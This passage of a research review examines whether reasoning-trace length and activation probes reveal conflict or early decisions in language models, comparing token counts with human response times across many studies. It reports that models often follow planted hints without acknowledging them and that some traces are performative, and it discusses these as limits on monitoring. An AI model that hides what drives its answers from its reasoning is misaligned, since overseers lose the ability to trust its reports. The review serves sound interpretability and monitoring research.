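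How closely reasoning length tracks human response time also depends on how the model learned to reason. Models like R1 learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which they try problems and get rewards for correct answers. Developers often make smaller models by distillation, training them to imitate the traces of a larger one. Hu and Wang cite earlier work by Hu and others in which distillation cut the average correlation with human times from 0.64 to 0.34, even though the smaller models still wrote extended traces that looked like the larger models'. An operator therefore can't assume that a rule about long traces from one model will hold for another just because the two write in a similar style.

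### Controlling for the length of the question

Trace length might match human response time simply because long questions take people longer to read and may also give a model more to repeat and discuss. Arthur (2026) removed the influence of question length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*.

Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation. In one of Arthur's items, the story begins with "Alec works at the renaissance fair" and ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act". You must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation. Arthur chose this kind of problem because its form doesn't show how hard it is. With syllogisms, a model could learn that certain forms are difficult and write more whenever it sees one.

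The study used 160 items and 120 people, each of whom answered 40 items. Item length had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, so reading was a large part of what the clock measured. Arthur used the length of the prompt to predict both the response time and the number of reasoning tokens, all on logarithmic scales, and then correlated what the predictions left over. The result is called a partial correlation. These are the values when each model answered every item once, always choosing the most probable next token:

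| Model | Partial correlation with human response time |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

All eight are statistically significant, so question length doesn't fully explain the match. Averaging the reasoning models' token counts for each item gave a correlation of 0.42. De Varda and colleagues had found 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning.

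The last row of the table shows DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1. Arthur got it to write out steps by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Its correlation was the lowest, but the difference from R1 was small enough to be chance. So some of the match with human times may appear whenever a capable model writes out its working, even without special training.

Arthur also had three of the models answer each item many times, with some randomness in their choice of words, and averaged the token counts. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55, Qwen3-32B's from 0.23 to 0.32, and R1's only slightly. The estimates took 19 runs to stabilize for GPT-OSS-20B, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 8 for R1. Arthur compares this to averaging response times over many people, which removes the effect of anyone who was distracted on a particular question. Someone monitoring a model in use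 usually has only one run, so they can't average out the noise.

Human response times are noisy, so no model could predict them perfectly. Arthur estimated how much of their variation was predictable and found that GPT-OSS-120B, in the best single-run result, accounted for only 35 percent of that predictable variation.

The same items were also difficult for both people and models. People were right 82.5 percent of the time on the items that R1 got right, but only 47.8 percent of the time on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing. An item that splits people like this might be slow because the two explanations are about equally good, as a drift diffusion model would suggest, or because there is more to think through before either explanation makes sense. The correlation between human times and trace lengths would be similar in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter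 has to vary the balance of the evidence separately from the amount of it.

### Does a trace accumulate evidence?

Counting letters makes this possible. Suppose you watch a stream of Es and Hs and have to say which letter is more common. If you decide by a diffusion process, you keep track of how far ahead one letter is and answer when its lead is big enough, say ten. When 60 percent of the letters are E, the lead grows by 0.2 per letter on average. When only 52.5 percent are E, it grows by 0.05, and random variation has much more influence. The formulas for the drift diffusion model then give these results, with time measured in letters:

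| Share of the more common letter | Average letters needed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 98% |
| 57.5% | 60 | 95% |
| 55% | 76 | 88% |
| 52.5% | 92 | 73% |

The closest contest takes almost twice as long as the easiest one. If you waited for a lead of 20, the closest contest would take three times as long as the easiest. If you stopped at a lead of five, it would take only 1.3 times as long, but you would be right just 62 percent of the time in the closest contest. So a diffusion process that is accurate in close contests should be much slower in them than in easy ones. The total number of letters in the stream shouldn't matter, as long as you don't run out.

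Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave seven models this kind of task. Each model saw one letter per turn of a conversation and had to decide at the end which of two target letters had appeared more often. The researchers filled in the reply "WAIT" at every turn before the last, so that the model saw the whole sequence before deciding. At the last turn, it either answered directly or wrote a trace first. The researchers used the same four levels of balance as in the table for sequences of 40 letters. They also varied the number of letters from 20 to 60 while keeping the more common letter at 55 percent.

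The results were nearly the opposite of the diffusion prediction. In every model, traces grew markedly longer as the number of letters increased, and more weakly as the lead shrank. The models wrote more about sequences of 60 letters than sequences of 20, even though the lead was six letters in the longer sequences and only two in the shorter ones.

The traces show why the number of letters had a stronger effect than balance. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts, and sometimes went through the sequence again to check them. Counting 60 letters this way takes about three times as much writing as counting 20, whether or not the final score is close. A close score might prompt an extra check, which could explain the weaker effect of balance, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

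Xue and colleagues also measured how much the letter at each position in the sequence influenced the answer. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far too much influence, and performance was generally no better than guessing. When the models wrote a reasoning trace first, every position had nearly equal influence. This is hard to reconcile with a process that works through the letters in order and stops when one is far enough ahead, because letters after the stopping point would have no influence.

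The diffusion account could still hold if the models required a very large lead before stopping, but the process would then be practically the same as counting the whole list. If one letter finishes four ahead after 40 letters, there is only about a 5 percent chance that it was ever ten ahead. A process that required a lead of ten would therefore nearly always reach the end of the list, and the boundary would rarely affect when it stopped.

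The experiment is a limited test of the analogy. Every letter was already in the conversation before the trace began, while a person watching flickering dots is still receiving evidence. The prompt also gave the rough share of letters each target would make up, which indicated in advance how close the two shares would be. The split was never more uneven than 60 to 40, and a wider range might have shown a larger effect. The averages included traces that reached the 4,096-token limit, which could have hidden some differences among the longest ones. Xue and colleagues did not test people on the task, or any model that uses more than 12 billion parameters per token.

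They also didn't check whether the activations contained a running count before the trace began. They think the models build the count by writing it, because direct answers were so poor, but a model might have held a count that it couldn't use without a trace. This affects whether the task involves any conflict. If the evidence for each letter activates the corresponding answer, nearly equal numbers of Es and Hs should produce the most conflict. But if the model has no count until it writes one, neither answer is strongly active at the start, and a nearly equal split only means a long count with an uncertain result. The weak effect of balance therefore doesn't show that conflict fails to lengthen traces, though it does show that a trace can be long when there is little reason to think the model had made an early decision that anything could oppose.

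### What makes a trace stop

There is good evidence that problems that take people more effort also tend to take models more. The evidence comes from several tasks and model families, and it holds after controlling for question length. It doesn't show that people and models stop for the same reason. A diffusion process stops at a boundary, whereas a model counting letters seems to stop when it has finished counting. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found another difference in stopping: models write more when they get a given problem wrong than when they get it right, while people spend less time when they get it wrong.

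Conflict could still lengthen a trace without a boundary of this kind. When two documents disagree, a model has more to write about because it can discuss each one and then compare them. Steering adds nothing to the prompt, but it would lengthen the trace if it led the model to write out objections and answer them, as the model began to do with the "Baby Shark" request. If steering changed the decision without giving the model more to work through, the trace might not be longer than usual.

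## Reasoning length when the prompt pulls in two directions

Experimenters can create conflict by rewording a prompt, then check whether the reasoning trace gets longer. This tests whether conflict lengthens traces and doesn't require intervening directly on the model's activations. It can't show that length reveals hidden conflict, because the conflict is visible in the prompt. But if visible conflict doesn't lengthen traces, there is little reason to expect hidden conflict to.

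### Choosing between two offensive posts

The largest experiment of this kind is the content moderation study mentioned in the previous section, whose latest version is *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026). Davidson showed 1,854 people 15 pairs each of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Each post contained one of six kinds of insult or slur, or none. The posts also varied in swearing, topic, the author's apparent race and gender, replies and number of likes.

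When both posts contained the same kind of slur, or neither contained one, people took 31 percent longer to make their first click than on other pairs. Every model also wrote a longer trace on these pairs, always with a larger increase than in human time.

| Model | Extra reasoning length when slurs match | Correlation with human time, single decisions | Correlation with human time, grouped by slurs |
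|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 107% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 142% | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Kimi-VL 16B | 194% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 222% | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 306% | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Davidson assigned the slurs at random, so the matching slurs caused the longer traces. The posts were all of similar length, so reading time can't be the main explanation. The task also has no correct answer, whereas developers mostly train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. The models were therefore less likely to be repeating lengths they had memorised for familiar problems, although they may have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons.

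### Why grouping changes the correlation

In the last two columns of the table, reasoning length hardly predicts how long one person takes over one pair, but it predicts the average time for a kind of pair almost perfectly. Human response times are so noisy that the relationship is hard to see in a single decision, but averaging removes most of the noise.

Suppose that the combination of slurs accounts for a variance of $\sigma_k^2$ in people's log response times and that everything else adds $\sigma_e^2$. If you average $n$ decisions about the same combination, the share of the variation in those averages that comes from the slurs is

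$$R_n = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

If the slurs account for 5 percent of the variation in single response times, even a perfect measure of their effect could have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ with those times. The 28 combinations of slurs have an average of 967 decisions each. Averaging that many decisions raises the share from 5 percent to 98 percent and the highest possible correlation to 0.99, the ceiling Davidson estimated from the data.

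Between these extremes, the correlations rise as the ceiling rises. When Davidson grouped pairs by slurs, topics and the authors' identities, with about six pairs per group, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.41 and the ceiling was 0.43. When he grouped them by slurs and topics only, the correlations were 0.74 to 0.80 and the ceiling was 0.88. Averaging alone doesn't produce this rise. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of similar size, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, because random groups average away the effect of the slurs along with the noise.

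The low correlation for single decisions is therefore mostly due to people, and it understates how much an operator can learn from one trace. A more useful measure is how much of the variation in trace length comes from the slurs. Whether the slurs matched accounted for 20 percent of the variation in log reasoning length for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17 percent for Grok 4. The effect is real, but most of the variation comes from something else.

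Reasoning length also indicated which decisions a person might dispute. Models chose the same post as the person 75 to 95 percent of the time for pairs with the shortest fifth of traces. Agreement fell to 51 to 63 percent for pairs with the longest fifth, compared with 50 percent from guessing. An operator could reasonably send the long cases to a human moderator without knowing whether the model was in conflict.

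### Equal options and opposed options

Two posts with the same slur are equally offensive, but choosing which one to remove creates a conflict only if there is a strong case for removing each. That might be true of two racist posts, but it isn't true of two harmless ones.

People took 69 percent longer when neither post had a slur than when one post was racist and the other had no slur. For the same comparison, the models used between 109 percent more tokens (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 1,009 percent more (Qwen 3.5 9B). People were slowest when both posts were inoffensive or only mildly offensive. If conflict were causing the delay, they should have been slower with more offensive posts, because Berlyne requires conflict to rise with the strength of the options.

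Grok 4's behavior is closer to what we would expect from internal conflict. It used nearly 12 times as many tokens to choose between a homophobic post and a racist one as to choose between a racist post and one with no slur, while people took only 26 percent longer. But even this increase could come from a close comparison that takes many tokens to work through, without any conflict between the answers.

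Davidson's explanation is that a slur in only one post offers a shortcut. If the slurs match, the model can't use that shortcut and has to consider everything else. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning support this. Davidson and two assistants coded 200 of them and found that 95 percent mentioned the posts' topics when the slurs matched, compared with 78 percent when they differed. Replies and likes also came up more often when the slurs matched, so the traces were longer at least partly because there was more to discuss. In one case, Gemini chose a post because it had 26 likes and a reply agreeing with it, while the other had two likes.

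A test of whether conflict lengthens reasoning would need prompts in which different features favour different answers. For example, one post might have the worse slur while the other has far more likes and a supportive reply. If it does, the reasoning trace should be longer than when the slur, the likes and the reply all favour the same post. Davidson varied these features independently, so the design allows this comparison.

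### Instructions that go against learned associations

The Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure bias, sets up this kind of opposition. People sort words or pictures to the left or right as fast as they can. In one round, White people and good things go on one side and Black people and bad things go on the other. In another round, the pairings are swapped. People are typically slower in one round, and psychologists have taken the faster pairing to be the one that fits their automatic associations. This interpretation is disputed even for people. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports an analysis of 109,000 sessions, which found that people's efforts to avoid mistakes explained the results better than automatic associations did.

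*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapted the test for models by counting tokens instead of milliseconds. Each prompt lists the words for two groups and two categories, then gives a rule such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". The model then categorises one word, such as "Steve". In the other condition the rule is reversed, so the correct answer for "Steve" is "family".

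This is a better test of conflict than the paired posts. Both versions have the same words, the same two options and a rule that settles the answer in one step. They differ in whether the rule agrees with associations the model probably learned from its training text.

Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings of each request. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026. The effect sizes below come from the September 2025 preprint and exclude cases where the model refused to answer. Each is the difference in average token count divided by the standard deviation of the counts. A positive number means the model reasoned longer, on average, when the rule went against the usual association.

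| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
| White and Black Americans, first word list | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| White and Black Americans, second word list | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
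| White and Black Americans, third word list | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Men and women, career or family | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Men and women, maths or arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.74 |
| Men and women, science or arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| Mental and physical illness, temporary or permanent | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Young and old people, pleasant or unpleasant | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

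Values between −0.12 and 0.09 are too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Nearly all the other values for the first four models are positive. The average o3-mini trace in the flowers and insects test grew from 64 tokens to 126 when the rule made insects pleasant. Across the tests, o3-mini used about 53 percent more tokens when the rule opposed the association.

Every model's largest positive effect was in one of the first two tests. Prejudice against insects isn't an obviously sensitive subject, so these effects probably don't come from caution about sensitive subjects. The simplest explanation is that the rule contradicts something the model has learned.

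Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern as the other models on flowers and weapons but the opposite pattern on race and gender. Its traces averaged 280 tokens when it had to assign men to careers and women to families, and 213 for the reverse. Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely cause. The question of whether the task involved bias came up in 88 percent of Claude's traces and in less than 4 percent of the readable traces from the other models. Sixteen percent of Claude's traces mentioned the test by its usual abbreviation, "IAT".

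Lee and Lai point out a gap in this explanation. Claude wrote more about bias, and named the test more often, when the rule went against the stereotype. But on race, its traces were longer when the rule agreed with the stereotype. So its remarks about bias don't explain the difference in length in any simple way.

Claude's training may have discouraged stereotyping. An instruction to stereotype would then conflict with that training, and Claude would produce longer traces when the rule agreed with the stereotype. Its refusals fit this explanation. Claude refused 21 percent of all requests, and 84 percent of those refusals came when the rule agreed with the stereotype. o3-mini refused 6 percent, and 85 percent of its refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype. If this explanation is right, a longer trace would be a sign of conflict in both models, but you would need to know what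 each model had learned to tell which instruction caused the conflict.

The refusals were longer than ordinary answers, and nearly all of them were in the race tests. Putting them back in raises o3-mini's three race effects from about 0.65 or 0.7 to about 0.8, but makes no substantial difference for Claude.

The test comes close to showing a conflict that isn't visible in the text, because the topics in the traces did not readily explain the differences in length. But topic analysis is coarse. A trace could include an extra sentence like "that seems backwards, but the rule is clear" without changing topic, and a human reader would immediately see the conflict.

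In a similar study, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) compared models with and without reasoning. They scored which words the models paired together, so they measured how reasoning affects the answer, not how conflict affects reasoning.

### Stroop tests without a clock

The Stroop and flanker tasks would be the natural next step because psychologists know a lot about how they slow people down. Researchers have given both to many models, but the three main studies did not count reasoning tokens.

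Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models a written Stroop task, in which the model has to give the colour stated in a label and ignore the word itself. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6 percent without conflict to 55.5 percent with it, while people's fell only from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. On the conflicting trials, the models answered with the word 37.6 percent of the time, so it clearly had a strong influence on their answers. But the task was untimed, and 51 of the 54 models answered without a reasoning trace.

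*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models that can interpret images. Some pictures had misleading labels, such as a tennis racket marked "skateboard". Others conflicted with the model's knowledge, such as a giraffe in the ocean shown with a question about where giraffes live. Average accuracy on the simpler tasks fell from 85 to 57 percent when the cues conflicted.

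The "computation" in that title refers to the number of parameters in the model. Wang and colleagues found that larger models handled the simpler conflicts better, and compared this to people doing better when they have more time. But large and small models differ in much more than how much computation they do. Comparing them is more like testing two different people than giving one person more time, and it doesn't show whether a given model does more computation when it faces a conflict.

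In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Xiaoyang Hu (2025) showed models images of two colour words, asked them to name the colours the words were printed in, and measured the probability they gave to the correct answer. When the second word didn't match its print colour, 12 of 13 models gave the correct colour a higher probability if the first word hadn't matched either. People show a similar benefit after a mismatched trial, though Hu notes that the first mismatch may just have made the task clearer to the models.

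Hu then found a group of internal features in one of them, InternVL 3.5 4B, that were more active after a conflict. Switching them off raised errors on a conflicting second word from 17.5 to 59.2 percent when the first word had not been in conflict, and from 2.5 to 20.8 percent when it had. Errors on words without a conflict hardly changed. The features therefore help the model give the right answer despite a competing one. They were also active in many unrelated contexts, though, so their activity alone would be a poor sign of conflict.

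An experimenter could easily count the tokens that reasoning models use on a written Stroop task, but would have to analyse correct answers and mistakes separately. In the drift diffusion example, leaning towards the wrong answer barely changed a person's average time, because quick mistakes offset slow correct answers. Average reasoning length could likewise change little for a model that often answers with the distracting word.

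### Misleading hints

Researchers usually use hints to study whether models leave influences out of their reasoning. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers added hints such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" to multiple-choice questions. Models often changed their answer to match the hint without mentioning it in the reasoning trace. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiment on thirty models with six kinds of hint, including leaked grading code and a small square marking the answer.

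Redwood counted only questions where the hint pointed to a different answer from the one the model gave without it. Every hint therefore conflicted with the model's own answer. The models followed wrong hints less often than right ones, but when they did follow a wrong hint, they were more likely to acknowledge it, typically by 34 percentage points. This may be because a model can find little else to justify a wrong answer, while a correct hint can lead it to a sound argument that works without mentioning the hint. Models therefore seem to omit the hint most often when they can find other reasons for the answer, which is when the least conflict is likely to remain.

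If an unmentioned hint left the model in conflict, its trace might be longer than one in which the hint is acknowledged. The evidence so far is negative. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young compared traces with the hint in the reasoning, the answer, both or neither, and found very similar lengths in all four groups. Ten models had enough cases to compare typical lengths when the hint appeared only in the reasoning and when it also appeared in the answer. The test statistic was 27, close to the 27.5 expected if the differences were perfectly balanced between longer and shorter. Some of the longest traces were cut off, which could hide a difference among them.

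The other paper, *Lie to Me*, found no consistent relationship across models between trace length and acknowledgment of hints either. GPT-OSS-120B had a median trace of 951 tokens and acknowledged 84.9 percent of the hints that changed its answer, while OLMo-3-7B-Think had a median of 3,818 tokens and acknowledged 56.9 percent. This is weaker evidence because models differ in their usual trace length for many reasons.

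Young's comparisons don't show whether the hints themselves made the traces longer. That would require comparing trace lengths for each question with and without its hint. Some hints might even shorten a trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples where a hint changes the model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. In one, the model goes to the hinted answer, skipping lines of reasoning that had been correct and options such as glaciers and grasslands. A detector that looks for long traces would miss a case like this.

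It is also hard to decide which traces acknowledge a hint. Redwood couldn't reproduce Anthropic's results for DeepSeek-R1, and found that an older Claude model rated the same traces as much less open about the hints than a newer one did. Any comparison of length between traces with and without an acknowledgement depends on those ratings.

### When a document contradicts the model

The most common prompt conflict in everyday use is probably between a document and what the model learned in training, for instance when a model answers from search results. There seems to be no published experiment that first establishes what a reasoning model has learned about a topic, then contradicts it with a document and measures how much longer its reasoning trace becomes.

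The closest result is in *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), which gave a model questions with helpful, irrelevant or misleading information. With the model's thinking mode on, responses were shortest with helpful information and much longer with misleading information. The comparison with irrelevant information suggests that the extra length isn't just due to having more text to read. The paper suggests that the model may have been trying to reconcile conflicting cues.

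That explanation requires the model to have had some evidence against the misleading information. If it didn't have the answer, the information might have led to unproductive reasoning without creating any conflict. The measurement also covers the whole response, so some of the extra length could be in the answer rather than the reasoning.

A conflict can arise even when the question contains no misleading text. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models form a rough guess as soon as they read a question, and reflect excessively when their later reasoning disagrees with it. Removing the question reduced redundant reasoning, and planting a guess changed its amount accordingly, which supports a causal link. Dang and colleagues also found signs that the guess has this effect because the model keeps paying too much attention to the question.

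This experiment comes closest of all these to showing a hidden conflict that lengthens a trace, because the model may never write down its first guess. The result also means that a trace can be long because the model is correcting a wrong early guess, which an operator would hardly want to prevent.

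## Decisions that can be read before the reasoning begins

A model can correct an early guess, and steering can oppose an early decision, only if that guess or decision exists before the model starts writing. Most of the evidence for early decisions comes from probes, which often predict what a model will do before it writes a word. Showing that the probes are detecting a decision is harder.

### How a probe learns to predict a decision

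Esakkiraja and colleagues collected the activations for their probes after each model had finished responding. They ran the finished text back through the model in a single pass and saved the model's activations at nine positions, the first just before the reasoning trace. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so this second pass recovers what the model computed at each position as it wrote the response.

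For each request, the probe turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability $p$ of a tool call. The label $y$ is 1 if the model called a tool and 0 if it didn't, and training penalises the probe by

$$-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

For the "Baby Shark" request, the model didn't call a tool and the probe gave 0.16, so the penalty would be 0.17. If the model had called a tool, the penalty for the same reading would have been 1.83. Training reduces the total penalty by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction $(y-p)\mathbf{x}$, so a tool call that the probe failed to predict moves the weights towards the activations for that request.

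A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so Esakkiraja and colleagues split the requests into five equal parts, trained on four and tested on the other, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They did this separately for each position and for about every fourth layer.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the measure used for lie detection, which here compares requests that led to a tool call with requests that didn't. If the readings for both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the groups are the same size, the best cut-off classifies a share

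$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

of requests correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 then means about 88 percent correct, and 0.90 means about 82 percent.

AUROC depends only on how the probe's scores are ranked. A probe that gave 0.52 to every request that led to a tool call and 0.51 to every other request would have a perfect AUROC of 1. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model has firmly decided, or that it uses the information the probe detects.

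Any probe applied before the trace begins is also limited, because the activations at that point depend entirely on the prompt. If a model responds to the same request ten times and calls a tool in seven of them, its activations before the trace are the same all ten times, so the best prediction a probe can make is a 0.7 probability of a tool call. The probe can detect this leaning, but whether the model calls the tool in a given run depends on the words it samples in the trace.

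### Tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, another small open-weight reasoning model, on two benchmarks. When2Call has 3,952 requests. A tool call is the right response to about 57 percent of them, and for the rest the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say it can't help. The researchers built the other benchmark from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) by combining requests that the available tools can handle with requests they can't.

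Just before the reasoning trace began, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC then fell to its lowest point about 5 percent of the way into the trace and recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The first and last readings agreed on more than 80 percent of requests, whereas unrelated readings would agree on about half.

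The last reading matched the model's action almost perfectly. So when the first and last readings disagreed, either the model changed its decision while writing or the probe misread its initial leaning. If the model often changed its decision, the requests where the readings disagreed should have longer traces even without steering, but the paper doesn't compare their lengths. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same dip and recovery, but its early and final readings agreed less.

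### Answers to yes-or-no questions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers present before the reasoning in five models that write out steps when asked but have no special training in reasoning. The questions included whether a sentence about Iwo Jima that mentions an iPhone contains an anachronism, and whether a black book is leftmost on a shelf. They subtracted the average activation for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers to get a direction, then measured how closely the activations for new questions lined up with it. They took the activations from the last token before the reasoning.

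They also removed the reasoning from 50 correct responses per model and task, or replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the wrong answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed. These are averages over the five models:

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
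|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78% | 80% | 7% | 68% |
| Social judgements | 0.996 | 86% | 86% | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.91 | 72% | 82% | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | 69% | 78% | 6% | 32% |

The probes did best on the two tasks where reasoning hardly improved accuracy, which makes sense if the models could already answer those questions. But even when an early answer was clear, it could still change. The probes predicted the original answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, yet wrong reasoning changed most of them.

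For logical deduction, the probes were weak, which suggests that the models worked out the answer while writing. Yet removing the reasoning changed only 6 percent of the answers. Perhaps the answer was present early in a form the probes couldn't detect, or the models could work it out in the few words that remained. A weak probe is therefore only modest evidence that a model hasn't decided before it starts reasoning.

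To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they repeated this with random directions of the same size at right angles to it. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones did for every model and task. In one case, it led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and change its answer accordingly. The random directions also changed some answers, and at high strengths they often changed about half, as guessing would.

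This comparison makes it unlikely that the changes came only from damage to the model's reasoning. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have changed the answer directly without altering any earlier decision.

The one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-20B, gave weaker results. Its AUROC was above 0.9 for anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks, and steering changed hardly any more answers than random directions did. They suggest that reasoning models settle their answers mostly while writing. That may be true of these questions, but Esakkiraja and colleagues changed tool calls by steering two other reasoning models.

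### When the answer settles

A model can reach an answer early and still write a long trace. Boppana and colleagues tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B through their traces using probes that combine the activations of all the tokens so far. They also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately, and asked another language model to predict the answer from the partial text.

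They compared how quickly the probe and the text reader became more accurate over the course of the trace. A difference near zero means the answer became readable in the text about as quickly as in the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on easy questions, which mostly test recall, and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard questions the answer could be read from its activations earlier than from its text.

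On one easy question, about the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of over 90 percent from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. An operator would be wrong to take the length of this trace as a sign of conflict.

Another question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. DeepSeek-R1 initially leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38, the model's reasoning turned to how the versions differ, and both the trace and the probe switched to the correct answer.

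Changes of direction in the text were also more common when the model was less certain. On 215 of 522 easy questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer never fell below 90 percent. Backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisations appeared in 2 percent of the steps in those traces, compared with 4.5 percent in the others. Boppana and colleagues found that neither these moments nor shifts in the probe's reading consistently came first, so they can't say that one causes the other.

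In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also forced models to answer early, after every sentence of the trace. They left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their results describe answers that formed during the trace. The model often went from having no confident answer to its final one in a single sentence. This typically happened 13 to 23 percent of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 26B and 43 to 68 percent for GPT-OSS-20B.

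The models' reasoning after that point had much less influence on their answers. When Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning up to the deciding sentence, 61 percent of answers stayed the same. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after it, 95 percent stayed the same.

They also found that GPT-OSS-20B's traces on maths problems averaged 688 tokens when it was confident in a different answer along the way, and 306 when it went straight to its final answer. We would expect this if overcoming a rival answer takes extra writing, but harder problems probably also produce more wrong guesses and longer traces.

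How early a model settles on its answer varies greatly by task. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's activations favoured the correct answer at the same steps where its text had already stated it. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two matched at 61.9 percent of steps. The rate was 91 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on a logic benchmark but 4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark. An operator would have to check for early decisions on the task at hand.

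### A decision or a fact about the prompt

The BFCL benchmark mixes requests from two collections, so a probe could score well by recognising which collection a request came from. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, and a probe that detected this would correctly predict that the model won't call one.

A simple control is to train a second classifier on the words of the prompt and measure how much better a probe trained on the activations predicts the decision. Mendi and Bent (2026) used this control in *Why2Speak*, where Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. They compared the two classifiers within groups of similar conversations, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the type of conversation.

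Before the trace, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, barely above the 0.631 for the words alone. It stayed about as low through three quarters of the trace, then reached 0.976 at the end. The researchers also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, and a probe at the same position in that version reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the words alone. So their method can find an early decision when there is one, but it found little sign of one in the reasoning version.

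The activations before the trace did contain other information. A probe identified which of five kinds of help a conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time by chance. The model seems to have represented what kind of situation it was in before deciding whether to speak. Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal beyond what the words provided in longer, complete conversations, so their main result may not hold even for every version of this task.

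Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a comparison with the words alone. Some of their high AUROC could therefore come from features of the requests, and we can't tell how much.

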